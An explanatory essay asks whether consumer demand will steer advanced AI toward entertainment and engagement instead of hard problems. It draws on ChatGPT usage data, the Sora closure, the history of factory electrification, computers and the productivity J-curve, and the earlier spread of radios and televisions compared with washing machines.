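# Will demand pull advanced AI toward entertainment and engagement rather than hard problems?

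## What would it mean for demand to pull AI toward entertainment?

The same large AI model can make up a bedtime story, repair a company's billing software or search for the proof of a theorem. The companies that build models decide which skills to train into them, which products to build around them and who gets their compute, the scarce processing power needed to train and run models. If most buyers want amusement, these companies may direct their training and compute toward it and leave what remains for work on diseases, materials and mathematics.

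Computing power used to render joke videos could instead run part of a search for a mathematical proof. Two events of 2026 illustrate this range of uses. In late March OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it would close Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. OpenAI wanted the computing resources for its coding and business products, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tangermann's *Slopped Out*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had found it working with Anthropic's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent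 mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

### Demand pull and technology push

What people will pay for affects which technologies firms develop and how people use them. Economists call this influence "demand pull". When firms expect more demand for a technology, they invest more in looking for innovations because a successful one would earn them more. A retail chain that offers good money for a customer-service bot creates demand pull. The opposite is "technology push", in which what engineers can build, or want to build, decides what reaches the market. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) gives the example of high-fructose corn syrup, which came out of medical research on cell metabolism by people who weren't trying to make a sweetener.

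Chidamber and Kon reviewed eight well-known studies and found no general answer to whether demand pull or technology push has the stronger influence on innovation. Several studies of individual firms favour pull. In one from 1969, based on interviews, recognition of a technical opportunity was a primary factor in only 21% of successful innovations, against 45% for market factors and 30% for manufacturing needs. But the sample included only successes, and products seldom succeed without demand, so some of this result comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Studies that cover a short period will also mostly catch quick, market-led projects, since one review put the gap between the information that prompts an innovation and its first use at eight to fifteen years. Research on whole economies, or on one invention over several decades, finds a larger role for push. This is a reason to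 be careful about assuming that this year's customers will determine what AI becomes.

The economists Mowery and Rosenberg complained in 1979 that studies of demand pull confused human wants, which have no limit, with market demand. If a hundred million people enjoy making cartoon pictures on free accounts, they have a want, which becomes market demand when they subscribe or when an advertiser pays to reach them. Advertisers can already do this, because ChatGPT now shows ads to users on its Free and Go plans. About three-quarters of requests on the Free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026).

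Even demand backed by money may not produce important inventions. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) studied wind power, where government policy created a market worth billions of dollars. Filings of highly cited patents, a rough marker of important inventions, fell steeply as that market grew. This was partly because manufacturers had quickly converged on one turbine design, which left less room for radical improvement. Inventors also doubted that the policies would last long enough to repay several years of work, and research funding was declining. So a boom in sales of AI products, whether for entertainment or work, would not by itself show that deeper research was speeding up.

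### Entertainment, engagement and hard problems

Entertainment use here means using AI for amusement, role-play, company or passing the time. An example is chatting with an imitation of Draco Malfoy on Character.AI, a site for conversations with invented or famous characters. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) gives a similar list (AI that can "divert, amuse, tell stories, or just help pass the time") but uses a broader definition. It counts news among the entertainment industries and treats the BBC's automated local weather bulletins as part of entertainment's spread into daily life. Including uses like these makes a forecast that entertainment will dominate much easier to fulfil.

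Engagement, unlike entertainment, is about how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* (Romero, 2025) names two common measures, monthly active users and average session length. A person who consults a chatbot about her tax return every evening for a month is highly engaged and probably not entertained. Companies can therefore train a product for engagement, known as engagement optimization, even if the product has nothing to do with entertainment.

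Hard problems need long effort from experts, and solving them would benefit many people. Curing a disease is the standard example. The Riemann hypothesis clearly needs that effort, but solving it would benefit people outside mathematics less directly.

Much AI use falls into neither group. OpenAI's researchers publish monthly figures on what people ask ChatGPT, using a language model to sort a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. In September 2026, practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent study of 3.4 million conversations shared by a panel of Americans, similarly found that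 health was the largest of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten, ahead of both work and image-making.

Not all use outside work is entertainment. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the ChatGPT sample in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, but the other requests can be practical ones, such as questions about a rash or a leaking tap. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites an earlier analysis in which games and role-play made up only 0.4% of messages. The media category, which OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes as the fastest-growing use, also covers more than amusing pictures, since it includes analysing and retrieving media as well as creating them.

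The sample misses some work use and some entertainment use. It leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns. It also leaves out under-18s and every app made purely for entertainment.

### How a technology reaches the whole economy

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through homes, firms and countries after its invention. ChatGPT diffused quickly. It appeared in November 2022, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. But different uses of one technology can diffuse at very different speeds. A household can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a factory or a hospital may have to reorganise first.

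AI is widely thought to be a general purpose technology, like the steam engine, the electric motor or the computer. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) defines such a technology as one that many sectors use, that has room to keep improving, and whose improvements make research and development in those sectors more productive. A better electric motor, for instance, helps engineers design better machine tools. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also counts the internet and the factory system as examples.

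Transformative impact is a change in economic growth or living standards on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky described two main routes. AI could become able to do a very wide range of jobs, for example those that earn more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or it could contribute so much to science and engineering, perhaps in only one field, that some other transformative technology arrived sooner. This second route does not require most people to use AI for anything serious.

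### Three claims that need separating

Worries about AI and entertainment usually bundle together three claims:

1. Most use of AI will be entertainment.
2. Companies will direct the development of AI toward entertainment.
3. AI's economic impact will therefore be smaller, or come later, than people forecast.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose that seven in ten requests to a company's model are for entertainment, such as jokes, stories and pictures, but nearly all of the company's income comes from firms that use the model to write software. The company will still train its next model to write better software, and how well that model tells jokes will be a by-product.

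Even if companies build mainly for entertainment, the economic impact could still arrive in full and on time, because skills and hardware can carry over to other uses. A model that keeps track of a long interactive story has to handle long documents, which a lawyer also needs. Entertainment income can also pay for other research. And on Karnofsky's science route, a small group with good access to a strong model might matter more than a billion people making videos. The whole argument probably depends on how much carries over in practice, which is an empirical question. If training for entertainment teaches a model little that a laboratory can use, there is a much stronger case that building for entertainment would reduce or delay the economic impact.

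AI's impact could also disappoint without any pull toward entertainment, because firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that demand had pulled AI toward entertainment. Predicting that the impact will come later is also different from predicting that it will be smaller. If a cure arrives five years late, the delay is a real loss, but patients after that still benefit.

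Kommers and Holtzman expect demand to pull AI toward entertainment because they think AI companies will need the revenue to recover their spending on infrastructure. Romero expects companies that miss their grander goals to settle for products that hold attention, though he grants that they also work on deep problems to a lesser degree. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, took the video app Sora as a sign that OpenAI was giving up on remaking the economy and turning to advertising. A LessWrong user asked, in *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, why a company racing toward very powerful AI would devote staff and compute to such products.

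The most prominent doubter is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has a stake in the question. In a post quoted by The Independent, he told critics of Sora that the company needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort went to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across intellectual work). When Sora closed, he said that OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

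The closure fits his account better than Newport's, but it involves only one product, and the reports differ on the cause. Tangermann stresses the competing need for compute, while Boing Boing stresses that users lost interest. Demand could have played a part in either case. If business customers were worth more to OpenAI than people scrolling through videos, then demand pulled it away from entertainment.

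### Shares and amounts

Much of the disagreement also depends on whether people are talking about a share of AI or an amount of it. The amount of compute that goes to hard problems equals the total multiplied by their share. It grows whenever the total rises by a larger factor than the share falls. With invented numbers:

| Year | Total compute | Share for hard problems | Amount for hard problems |
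|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 3 | 900 | 5% | 45 |

The share of compute going to hard problems drops by three-quarters, but the amount more than doubles. If total compute rose only by half each year, to 150 and then 225, the amount going to hard problems would instead fall from 20 to 15 and then to about 11.

Work use of ChatGPT followed a pattern like the one in the table. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in the year to June 2025, while the number of work messages rose steadily. For the longer fall in Rijo's figures, from 51.6% to 32.2%, total requests would have had to grow by about 60% to keep the number of work requests level.

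Counting messages is a crude way to measure this, however, because a request for a birthday rhyme counts the same as an instruction that sets a model working for hours. Entertainment could account for most messages but a small part of the compute, or the reverse, since generating video takes a lot of compute.

The distinction is less reassuring in the short run. In any given month a company has a fixed stock of processors, so giving more to one use leaves less for others, which is roughly the position OpenAI was in when it closed Sora. Even over several years, hard problems can lose out while the amount they receive grows. Had they kept their 20% share in the table, they would have had 180 units in the third year instead of 45. The same numbers can therefore support both the claim that AI research on disease is growing and the claim that entertainment is depriving it of resources, depending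 on whether year three is compared with year one or with what it would have been at a constant share.

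## How quickly did electricity, computers and the internet change production, and is AI faster?

How much compute goes to serious work also depends on how quickly firms can put AI to good use. Firms took about forty years to do this with electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first drove machinery with it the next year, but factory productivity did not jump until the 1920s. If AI follows a similar path, households will put it to good use years before firms do, and a large share of casual use in the early years would be weak evidence that demand was pulling AI toward entertainment.

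### Why factories took forty years to electrify

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s usually had one central engine. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts and belts ran from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop until someone repaired it.

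The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement suited owners who wanted power from a distant river, or who needed so little power that a small steam engine would have wasted coal. In large plants, steam often remained cheaper. Fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a big saving on energy made little difference to the total.

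In the 1890s engineers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric did this at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps forty departments. One department could work at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and a breakdown stopped only the machines nearby. New factories could also have shapes that long shafts had made impractical, such as six wings at right angles to a main building. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%.

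The last step was to give every machine its own motor and remove the shafts. This raised the cost of equipment, because separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor shared by a group. Each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while the machines in a group rarely all peaked together. But managers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel where belts had hung, and companies could build light, single-storey factories because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures are probably too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and owners whose conversions had gone badly were less likely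 to report them.

Devine's national figures show how long all this took. The two productivity columns are indexes for US manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electric motors already supplied half of the power by 1919, so most of the gain came well after they had become common.

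The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that owners had little to gain from scrapping a serviceable plant, so they often added motors to the equipment they had. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines for electric motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their product lines.

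Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories still generated 64% of the electricity for their motors, and utilities took another decade to become their main suppliers. Owners also needed help to use electricity well. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and sent engineers to install them for free, because replacing the shafts raised output only if someone also rethought how the work was done.

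When the gains came, they were broad. David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so it is unlikely that a few lucky inventions were responsible.

Electricity was only one of the causes, however. The war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Relative to general prices, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour just as electric power became cheap and economic conditions favoured investment in new plant. David and Wright do find that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, which supports the view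 that motors contributed. But companies that built new factories got motors, new layouts and new working practices at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The change took forty years in American conditions, and it might have been faster or slower in another country or decade.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth was still poor, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox.

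In 1990, Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Anyone who judged electricity by those figures would have badly underestimated it. The microprocessor, the chip that runs a personal computer, was about as old in 1990 as the light bulb was in 1900.

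Firms often used the first office computers, like the first electric motors, to do an old job in the old way. A shop that replaces its paper ledger with a spreadsheet saves a clerk some time. The shop gains much more if its tills send each sale to the warehouse, software reorders goods automatically and managers no longer spend their mornings counting stock. To do this, the company has to connect its software, agree on product codes with suppliers, retrain its managers and change who decides what to order. In a 2002 study of large American firms, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computers were worth more to firms that had also passed decisions down to their staff and employed more skilled people.

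Some of the reorganisation came from new firms replacing old ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, calculate that new American employers added about 2.8 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms that had started since 1978 had 42% of payroll jobs. These figures don't establish that computers caused the shift, because young firms might have created most of the new jobs without them. Esposito and Zhang also compared industries by how many automation patents related to their work. Established firms shrank faster in the more exposed industries during the 1980s, which is consistent with replacement, but the estimates for new firms are too imprecise to confirm that they added more jobs in those industries.

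Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by between 2.5% and 3% a year until about 2004. This faster growth began 24 years after the first microprocessor and 18 years after the first mass-market personal computers. Some of it came from the computer industry, which was making much better machines every year, and some from heavy users of computers such as retailers and wholesalers. In 1999, David and Wright thought they saw signs of faster growth to come. They were right for about five years, after which growth slowed again.

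The internet spread faster than computers had because it ran on computers and telephone lines that most firms already owned. In Esposito and Zhang's figures, 16% of employed Americans used it at work in 1997, about two years after it opened to business, and 42% did by 2001. Computers took until about 1990 to reach that share. But internet use at work was still at 42% in 2003. A shop could put up a website in a week, but it needed warehouses, deliveries and a way to handle returns before it could sell much online. How much the internet added to productivity is hard to say, since it spread in the same years as the productivity revival linked to computers.

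### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in a 2021 paper on the "productivity J-curve". A general purpose technology needs complementary investment in redesign, training and new equipment before it raises output. Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but they mostly don't count a new way of working, even though employees spent paid hours creating it.

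Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them instead redesign the firm's work around AI by cleaning up records, writing new procedures and training their colleagues. In year 4 they go back to their ordinary jobs, and the new system raises the firm's output to 115 units.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the redesign work |
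|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 2, although nobody is working less effectively, because the statistics leave out something valuable that the ten workers are making. In year 4 measured productivity rises by 28%, but the true rise is 15%. Even the 15% exaggerates technical progress, because part of it is the return on two years of unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point in a rough J shape.

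The dip appears only while hidden investment is growing faster than the rest of output. If the firm kept ten people on redesign every year, measured output would be too low but would not keep falling. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

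People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure, since they can read a rise as a sign that the technology works and a fall as a sign that firms are investing. Using the idea fairly requires separate evidence that firms are spending heavily on reorganisation. During electrification, output per unit of capital followed a J-shaped path, falling by half between 1879 and 1919 and then rising by half in ten years. That capital was mostly buildings and machines, which statisticians did count, so the dip has more to do with owners running old and new equipment side by side than with uncounted investment.

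### AI on the same clock

Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI training-data company micro1, start each technology's timeline at the first product people could use. They choose the Niagara Falls power line for electricity, the first mass-market personal computers for computing, the opening of the commercial internet, and, for AI, GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019.

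| Technology | First usable product | Use in production six to eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | about 10% of factory power |
| Computers | 1977 | 25% of workers |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% of workers |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% of workers |

By this measure, AI is well ahead of the computer and about level with the internet. The electricity row measures horsepower rather than people, so it is only a rough comparison.

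The starting dates are debatable, since very few people ever used GPT-2, but AI adoption is also faster than computer adoption with other starting dates. About 13 years after the microprocessor, 25% of workers used a computer, while 45% used generative AI about 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI. If we count from the IBM PC of 1981 and from ChatGPT instead, the percentages are the same, but the time is a little over three years in both cases.

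The 45% comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that the share using generative AI for their jobs was 33% in the third quarter of 2024, fell to 31% the next quarter and reached 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Ten points of that rise came in the last year. The polling company Gallup found that 50% of employees used AI at work in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites a survey that found use at work had fallen.

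People have adopted AI at home about as fast as they adopted the internet. Between 39% and 45% of American adults were using AI five to six years after GPT-2. Personal computers took 22 years to reach a similar share of households, and electric service took 26.

These are mostly American figures, and AI has spread unevenly across the world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

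### Access and deep use

The 45% includes workers who ask a chatbot only one question a month. Measures of how much people use AI are far lower. In Gallup's survey, only 13% of employees used it every day. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* draws on the same quarterly survey as the 45%. It reports that workers used AI in 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%.

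Use is also patchy among people who do the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they did with AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no more than 70% of the people who did any given task used AI for it.

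Bick and colleagues set out why this matters for output with a simple formula:

ΔY/Y = Σ ωₜ aₜ gₜ

The left side is the percentage gain in the whole economy's productivity. On the right, ωₜ is the share of all work that consists of task t, aₜ is the share of that task's workers who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much more productive AI makes them. The three are multiplied for each task, and the results are added up. Suppose analysing data is 5% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 25% more productive. This raises the economy's productivity by 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.5%. If everyone who analyses data used AI, the gain would be 1.25%, without any improvement in the technology.

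Some evidence suggests that people use AI for more tasks as they gain practice. Among AI users, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks, when the average worker did 4.7 tasks in total. But enthusiasts tend to start early, which could explain the difference. Bick and colleagues therefore also looked at people whose other tasks were ones that workers in general often used AI for. A ten-point rise in AI use on a person's other tasks went with a five-to-seven-point rise in the chance of using it for a given task. This is better evidence of learning, unless keen users had moved into jobs with AI-friendly tasks.

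Firms have adopted AI more slowly than workers have. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts adoption at about 18% of American firms at the end of 2025, when 41% of workers were using generative AI. By October 2026 the Census Bureau's figure for firms had risen to 24%. The Bureau's figures from before November 2025 aren't directly comparable with later ones, because its share jumped from 10% to 17% between October and November 2025, when it began asking about AI in any part of the business rather than only in producing goods or services. Firms of all sizes also count equally in the 24%. Big firms adopt AI more readily, so the share of people whose employers use it should be well above 24%. Some employees also use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it.

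The most detailed data on AI use inside firms comes from OpenAI's own records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and manage centrally, up to March 2026. All five authors are OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Total use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), grew about sevenfold in nine months. Among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, use grew about fourfold. For every 100 tokens those organisations generated at the start, they generated about 400 by the end and newcomers added about 300, so existing customers accounted for about half of the growth.

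This is much faster than anything in the history of factory motors, but token counts are a poor measure of value. A newer model that writes longer answers raises the count even if nobody gets more done, and a firm can produce thousands of documents without changing how it works. The tasks were varied but fairly conventional, with more than half of active users doing documentation or technical writing in a given week.

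Differences between adopters and non-adopters also suggest that complementary investment matters. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Up to 2021, adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on the administrative and sales costs that economists use as a rough measure of organisational know-how. Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A well-run firm might both spend more on its organisation and buy new software early. Some non-adopters may also use a rival's AI.

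### The latest productivity figures

American productivity growth is decent but not extraordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated early in 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019. In November it reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before. Both figures are above the roughly 1.5% a year of the 2010s and below the rate during the computer revival. Single quarters are nearly useless for judging AI because growth swings widely and the estimates are revised. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau had first estimated the 0.3% figure at 0.8%.

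In the survey of time savings, the share of work hours saved with AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters, or about 0.35 points a year. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, AI would have accounted for about a sixth of recent productivity growth. The true figure could be lower, because people overestimate their savings or spend some of the saved time on breaks. It could also be higher, because the survey question doesn't capture improvements in quality or tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI.

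Evidence from firms is mixed. Tech Newsday cites a survey in which more than 80% of companies using AI had yet to see productivity gains from lower costs or better use of staff. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper that did find gains. These varied by industry, and the paper forecast that they would strengthen during 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services. A J-curve would fit these results, but so would most firms having barely begun to use AI. Because few working hours are AI-assisted, me-too adoption, in which a firm buys licences and changes little else, is at least as good an explanation as hidden investment.

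### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Firms can use AI without new wiring, over the internet and on computers and phones that people already have. The supplier can also improve it for every customer overnight, whereas a factory owner who wanted better lathes had to buy them. The ChatGPT Enterprise records are consistent with this difference, because use accelerated early in 2026 at the same time among firms that had adopted at very different dates. That suggests something changed for all of them at once, such as the product itself. AI still requires heavy construction, and private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, but a few companies can build the data centres for everyone else.

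AI can also help firms reorganise around it, which electric motors could not do. A language model can write the code that connects it to a firm's billing records, draft new procedures and answer staff questions. This should shorten the technical part of reorganisation most. AI helps less with deciding which department loses its budget or who is responsible for mistakes.

Bick and colleagues' survey shows where such obstacles may matter. They used how much of each job a language model could help with to predict how many people in that job would use AI, then compared the prediction with actual use. They predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 8% did. For prescribing medical treatments, the prediction was 26% and actual use was 5%. They suggest that privacy rules, liability and fixed procedures limit the use of AI in work like this, though they did not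 ask workers for their reasons. Receptionists may also have little to gain from working faster. Chief executives and computer scientists, who have more freedom to decide how they work, used AI more than predicted.

Among people whose jobs involve obtaining formal documents or authorisation, however, 46% used AI for that task, compared with a predicted 9%. AI may therefore help people apply for permits faster while the offices that grant them take as long as before.

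New firms could get around some of these delays, as new factories did in the 1920s. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies which found that business formation rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. But through the first quarter of 2026, new establishments in industries more exposed to language models had created no more jobs than those in comparable industries, and existing establishments had not lost significantly more. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts almost no visible effect at this stage if AI's efficiency gains spread over about seven years, though they acknowledge that the payroll data would look the same if AI were having no effect.

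Forecasters disagree about how long these delays will last as AI improves, but they will probably vary by field. A start-up can win customers from an established software company within a year or two, but it can't easily replace a hospital or a regulator that has to approve a new drug. Some of the hard problems that people most want solved are in fields like these, so AI's effect there may come late even if demand is strong.

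## Did earlier technologies go to entertainment first?

Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) found that electrical goods for entertainment had spread faster than those for housework in the United States and Britain since the 1920s. Many households with electricity bought a radio long before a washing machine. Early household purchases are fairly good evidence of what people want from a technology, because a household can use a new machine without reorganising a factory or waiting for a regulator. The paper's finding is the strongest historical evidence that demand pulls technology toward entertainment, though it covers only what people bought for their homes.

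### Radios and washing machines

In 1922 fewer than 1% of American homes had a radio. *Bringing radio into America's homes* (Scott and Walker, 2016) puts the share at 45.8% in 1930 and 67.3% in 1935, so radio kept spreading through the worst years of the Depression. Television spread even faster. The US Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* lists 8,000 households with a television in 1946, 30.7 million in 1955 and 45.8 million in 1960. By 1960, 87% of American families owned one, according to the broadcaster WGBH.

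Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a post on a historian's blog, compares how long various products took to spread from 10% to 50% of American homes.

| Product | Years from 10% to 50% of homes |
|---|---|
| Video recorder | 2 |
| Radio | 5 |
| Microwave oven | 5 |
| Colour television | 6 |
| Mobile phone | 6 |
| Internet | 7 |
| Air conditioning | 16 |
| Telephone | 32 |
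| Dishwasher | 33 |
| Washing machine | 34 |

The 34 years given for the washing machine's spread, from 1930 to 1964, may be too long. In 1959, American investigators put the share of the country's homes with washing machines at 93%, so the two sources must be counting different machines or different homes. But electric washing machines existed by about 1908, so even by the higher figure they took half a century to spread as widely as television did in fifteen years.

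The table also starts counting at 10%, which leaves out the slow early years of some entertainment goods. American shops sold colour televisions from 1954, but only a tenth of homes had one by 1966. Engineers had a video recorder in 1952, but few people owned one until the late 1970s. synthesis.cc's *diffusion of new technologies* (2011) attributes the sudden rise in ownership to a change in integrated circuits, a key component of the recorders, rather than to a new wish to watch more television.

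By the end of the 1950s, televisions were much more common in British homes than washing machines or refrigerators. *The impact of 'stop-go' demand management policy on Britain's consumer durables industries* (Scott and Walker, 2017) reports that about two-thirds of homes had a television at the end of 1958. In England and Wales the next year, 29% of homes had a washing machine and 15% had a refrigerator, but 71% had a vacuum cleaner. Vacuum cleaners were the cheapest of the housework appliances and had been on sale for much longer than televisions.

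### Why the television came first

Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, set out the usual explanation. People value an hour of entertainment much more than an hour saved on housework, and the whole family enjoys a television, while a washing machine mainly helps the housewife. A husband who controls the money might also value his own entertainment over saving his wife work.

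The number of hours a technology saves or fills may matter even more than the value of each hour. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a mid-1940s test in which the Rural Electrification Authority timed a farm wife, Mrs Verett, doing laundry. A 38-pound load took her about four hours without electricity and 41 minutes with an electric washer, dryer and water heater, a saving of about three hours and twenty minutes. A television that a family of four watches for two hours every evening provides 56 person-hours of entertainment a week. Even if each of those hours were worth only a tenth as much as an hour of laundry saved, the television would still be the better buy.

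Bowden and Offer argue that people watched more and more television until additional viewing was no more satisfying than housework. So the last hour of an evening's viewing may have been worth very little to families, even though they valued having a television.

Early washing machines also saved less time than Mrs Verett's equipment did. In the 1920s and 1930s a housewife had to stay with the machine and feed each item through its wringer between stages of the wash. A commercial laundry would do the whole job for her, and in the American South most white families paid black laundresses very little to do it. *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America* (Scott, 2020) lists these among the reasons for slow sales. A trade magazine of the time complained that the washer had "no luxury appeal, and no entertainment value".

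Washing machine manufacturers had to send salesmen from door to door. The Easy Washing Machine Company made 70% to 75% of its sales this way. Maytag, the market leader, expected to make one sale for every six demonstrations, each a free wash in the customer's home. Radio makers also used door-to-door salesmen, but they started with eager customers, and until 1925 more Americans built their own radios than bought factory-made ones.

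The evidence about husbands is weaker. Scott and Pavlisa tested whether wives who earned more relative to their husbands were more likely to have a washing machine or refrigerator, as we would expect if earning a larger share of the income gave them more say. They found no such effect in British data from 1953 or from 1969 to 1981. The amount a wife earned did matter, however. In 1953, an extra £10 earned by the wife was associated with a rise of 0.19 percentage points in the chance of owning a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for an extra £10 earned by the husband. By the 1970s, the best predictor within the couple was how much the wife could earn per hour.

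This looks more like a decision about time than a struggle over money. When a woman can earn a good wage, each hour she spends scrubbing costs the family more in lost pay. But the cause could also run the other way, because a washing machine gives a woman more time for paid work.

### Price, plumbing and programmes

Price alone doesn't explain why British families chose televisions. Early in 1951 the average electric washing machine cost £44, about five and a half weeks' pay for a male manual worker, and the average refrigerator cost £72.50. The cheapest television in 1952 cost around £60, or nearly seven weeks' pay. The comparison is inexact because the government had raised the tax on all these goods in between, but a television was clearly a major expense.

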